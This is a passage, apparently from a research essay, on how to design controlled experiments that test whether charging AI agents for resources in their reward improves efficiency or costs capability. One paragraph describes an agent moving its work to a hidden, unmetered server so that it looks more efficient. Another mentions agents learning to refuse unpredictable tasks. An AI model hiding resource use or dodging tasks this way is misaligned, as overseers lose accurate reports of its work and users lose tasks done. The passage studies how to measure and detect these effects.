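| No charge and no limit | 100 units | 70% |
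| Default charge | 50 units | 60% |
| Control, limited to 50 units | 50 units | 67% |

If only the first two agents are compared, a critic could point to the 10-point drop in tasks solved, and a supporter to the rise of about 70% in tasks solved per unit. The control shows that 3 of the 10 points were lost because the agent had fewer resources, which would happen under any limit, and that the other 7 were lost because of the charge. If the control had solved 60%, the same as the charged agent, the reduction in resources would have explained the whole drop. If it had solved only 55%, the charge would have led the agent to use its resources better than a plain limit did.

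The measure of total resource use must include channels that the reward does not meter. Otherwise, an agent that moves its work to a hidden server will appear to have become more efficient. In an experiment, the designer can build the server and record all use of it, but keep those records out of the reward. The records would also show how much undeclared use remained, so one experiment could measure both the benefit of the charge and the useful capability lost.

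The way the control's limit is enforced can also bias the result. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, ending runs when they reached their budget worked less well than a gate. A control trained with such a cutoff would make the default charge look better than it is, so the control needs the best available method of keeping to a metered budget. Each agent also needs several training runs and several resource levels, since one agent may do better with a small budget and another with a large one.

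Separating results by type of task would help identify what capability is lost. Chen and colleagues note that existing benchmarks concentrate on hard problems, and call for sets that run from easy to hard, because unnecessary tool use shows up mainly on easy ones. To test a default charge, the set should also include tasks that need an unusual resource, and pairs of tasks that have the same average resource needs but differ in how predictable those needs are. If the agent attempts fewer of the unpredictable tasks, it has learned to refuse them. If it fails at tasks that need the unusual resource, the designer can tell it to use the resource and see whether it succeeds. If it does, it still has the skill but had stopped using it, and lowering the price may lead it to use the skill again. If it still fails, it probably never learned the skill and will need more training.

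Nobody appears to have run this comparison for a default charge. Kim and colleagues' banned-tool runs are the closest controlled test, but they remove a resource entirely and do not hold total resources equal. On HotpotQA, Chen and colleagues' charged agent solved more questions with fewer tool calls, which rules out a loss on that task without an equal-resource control, at least when tool calls are the only resource counted.
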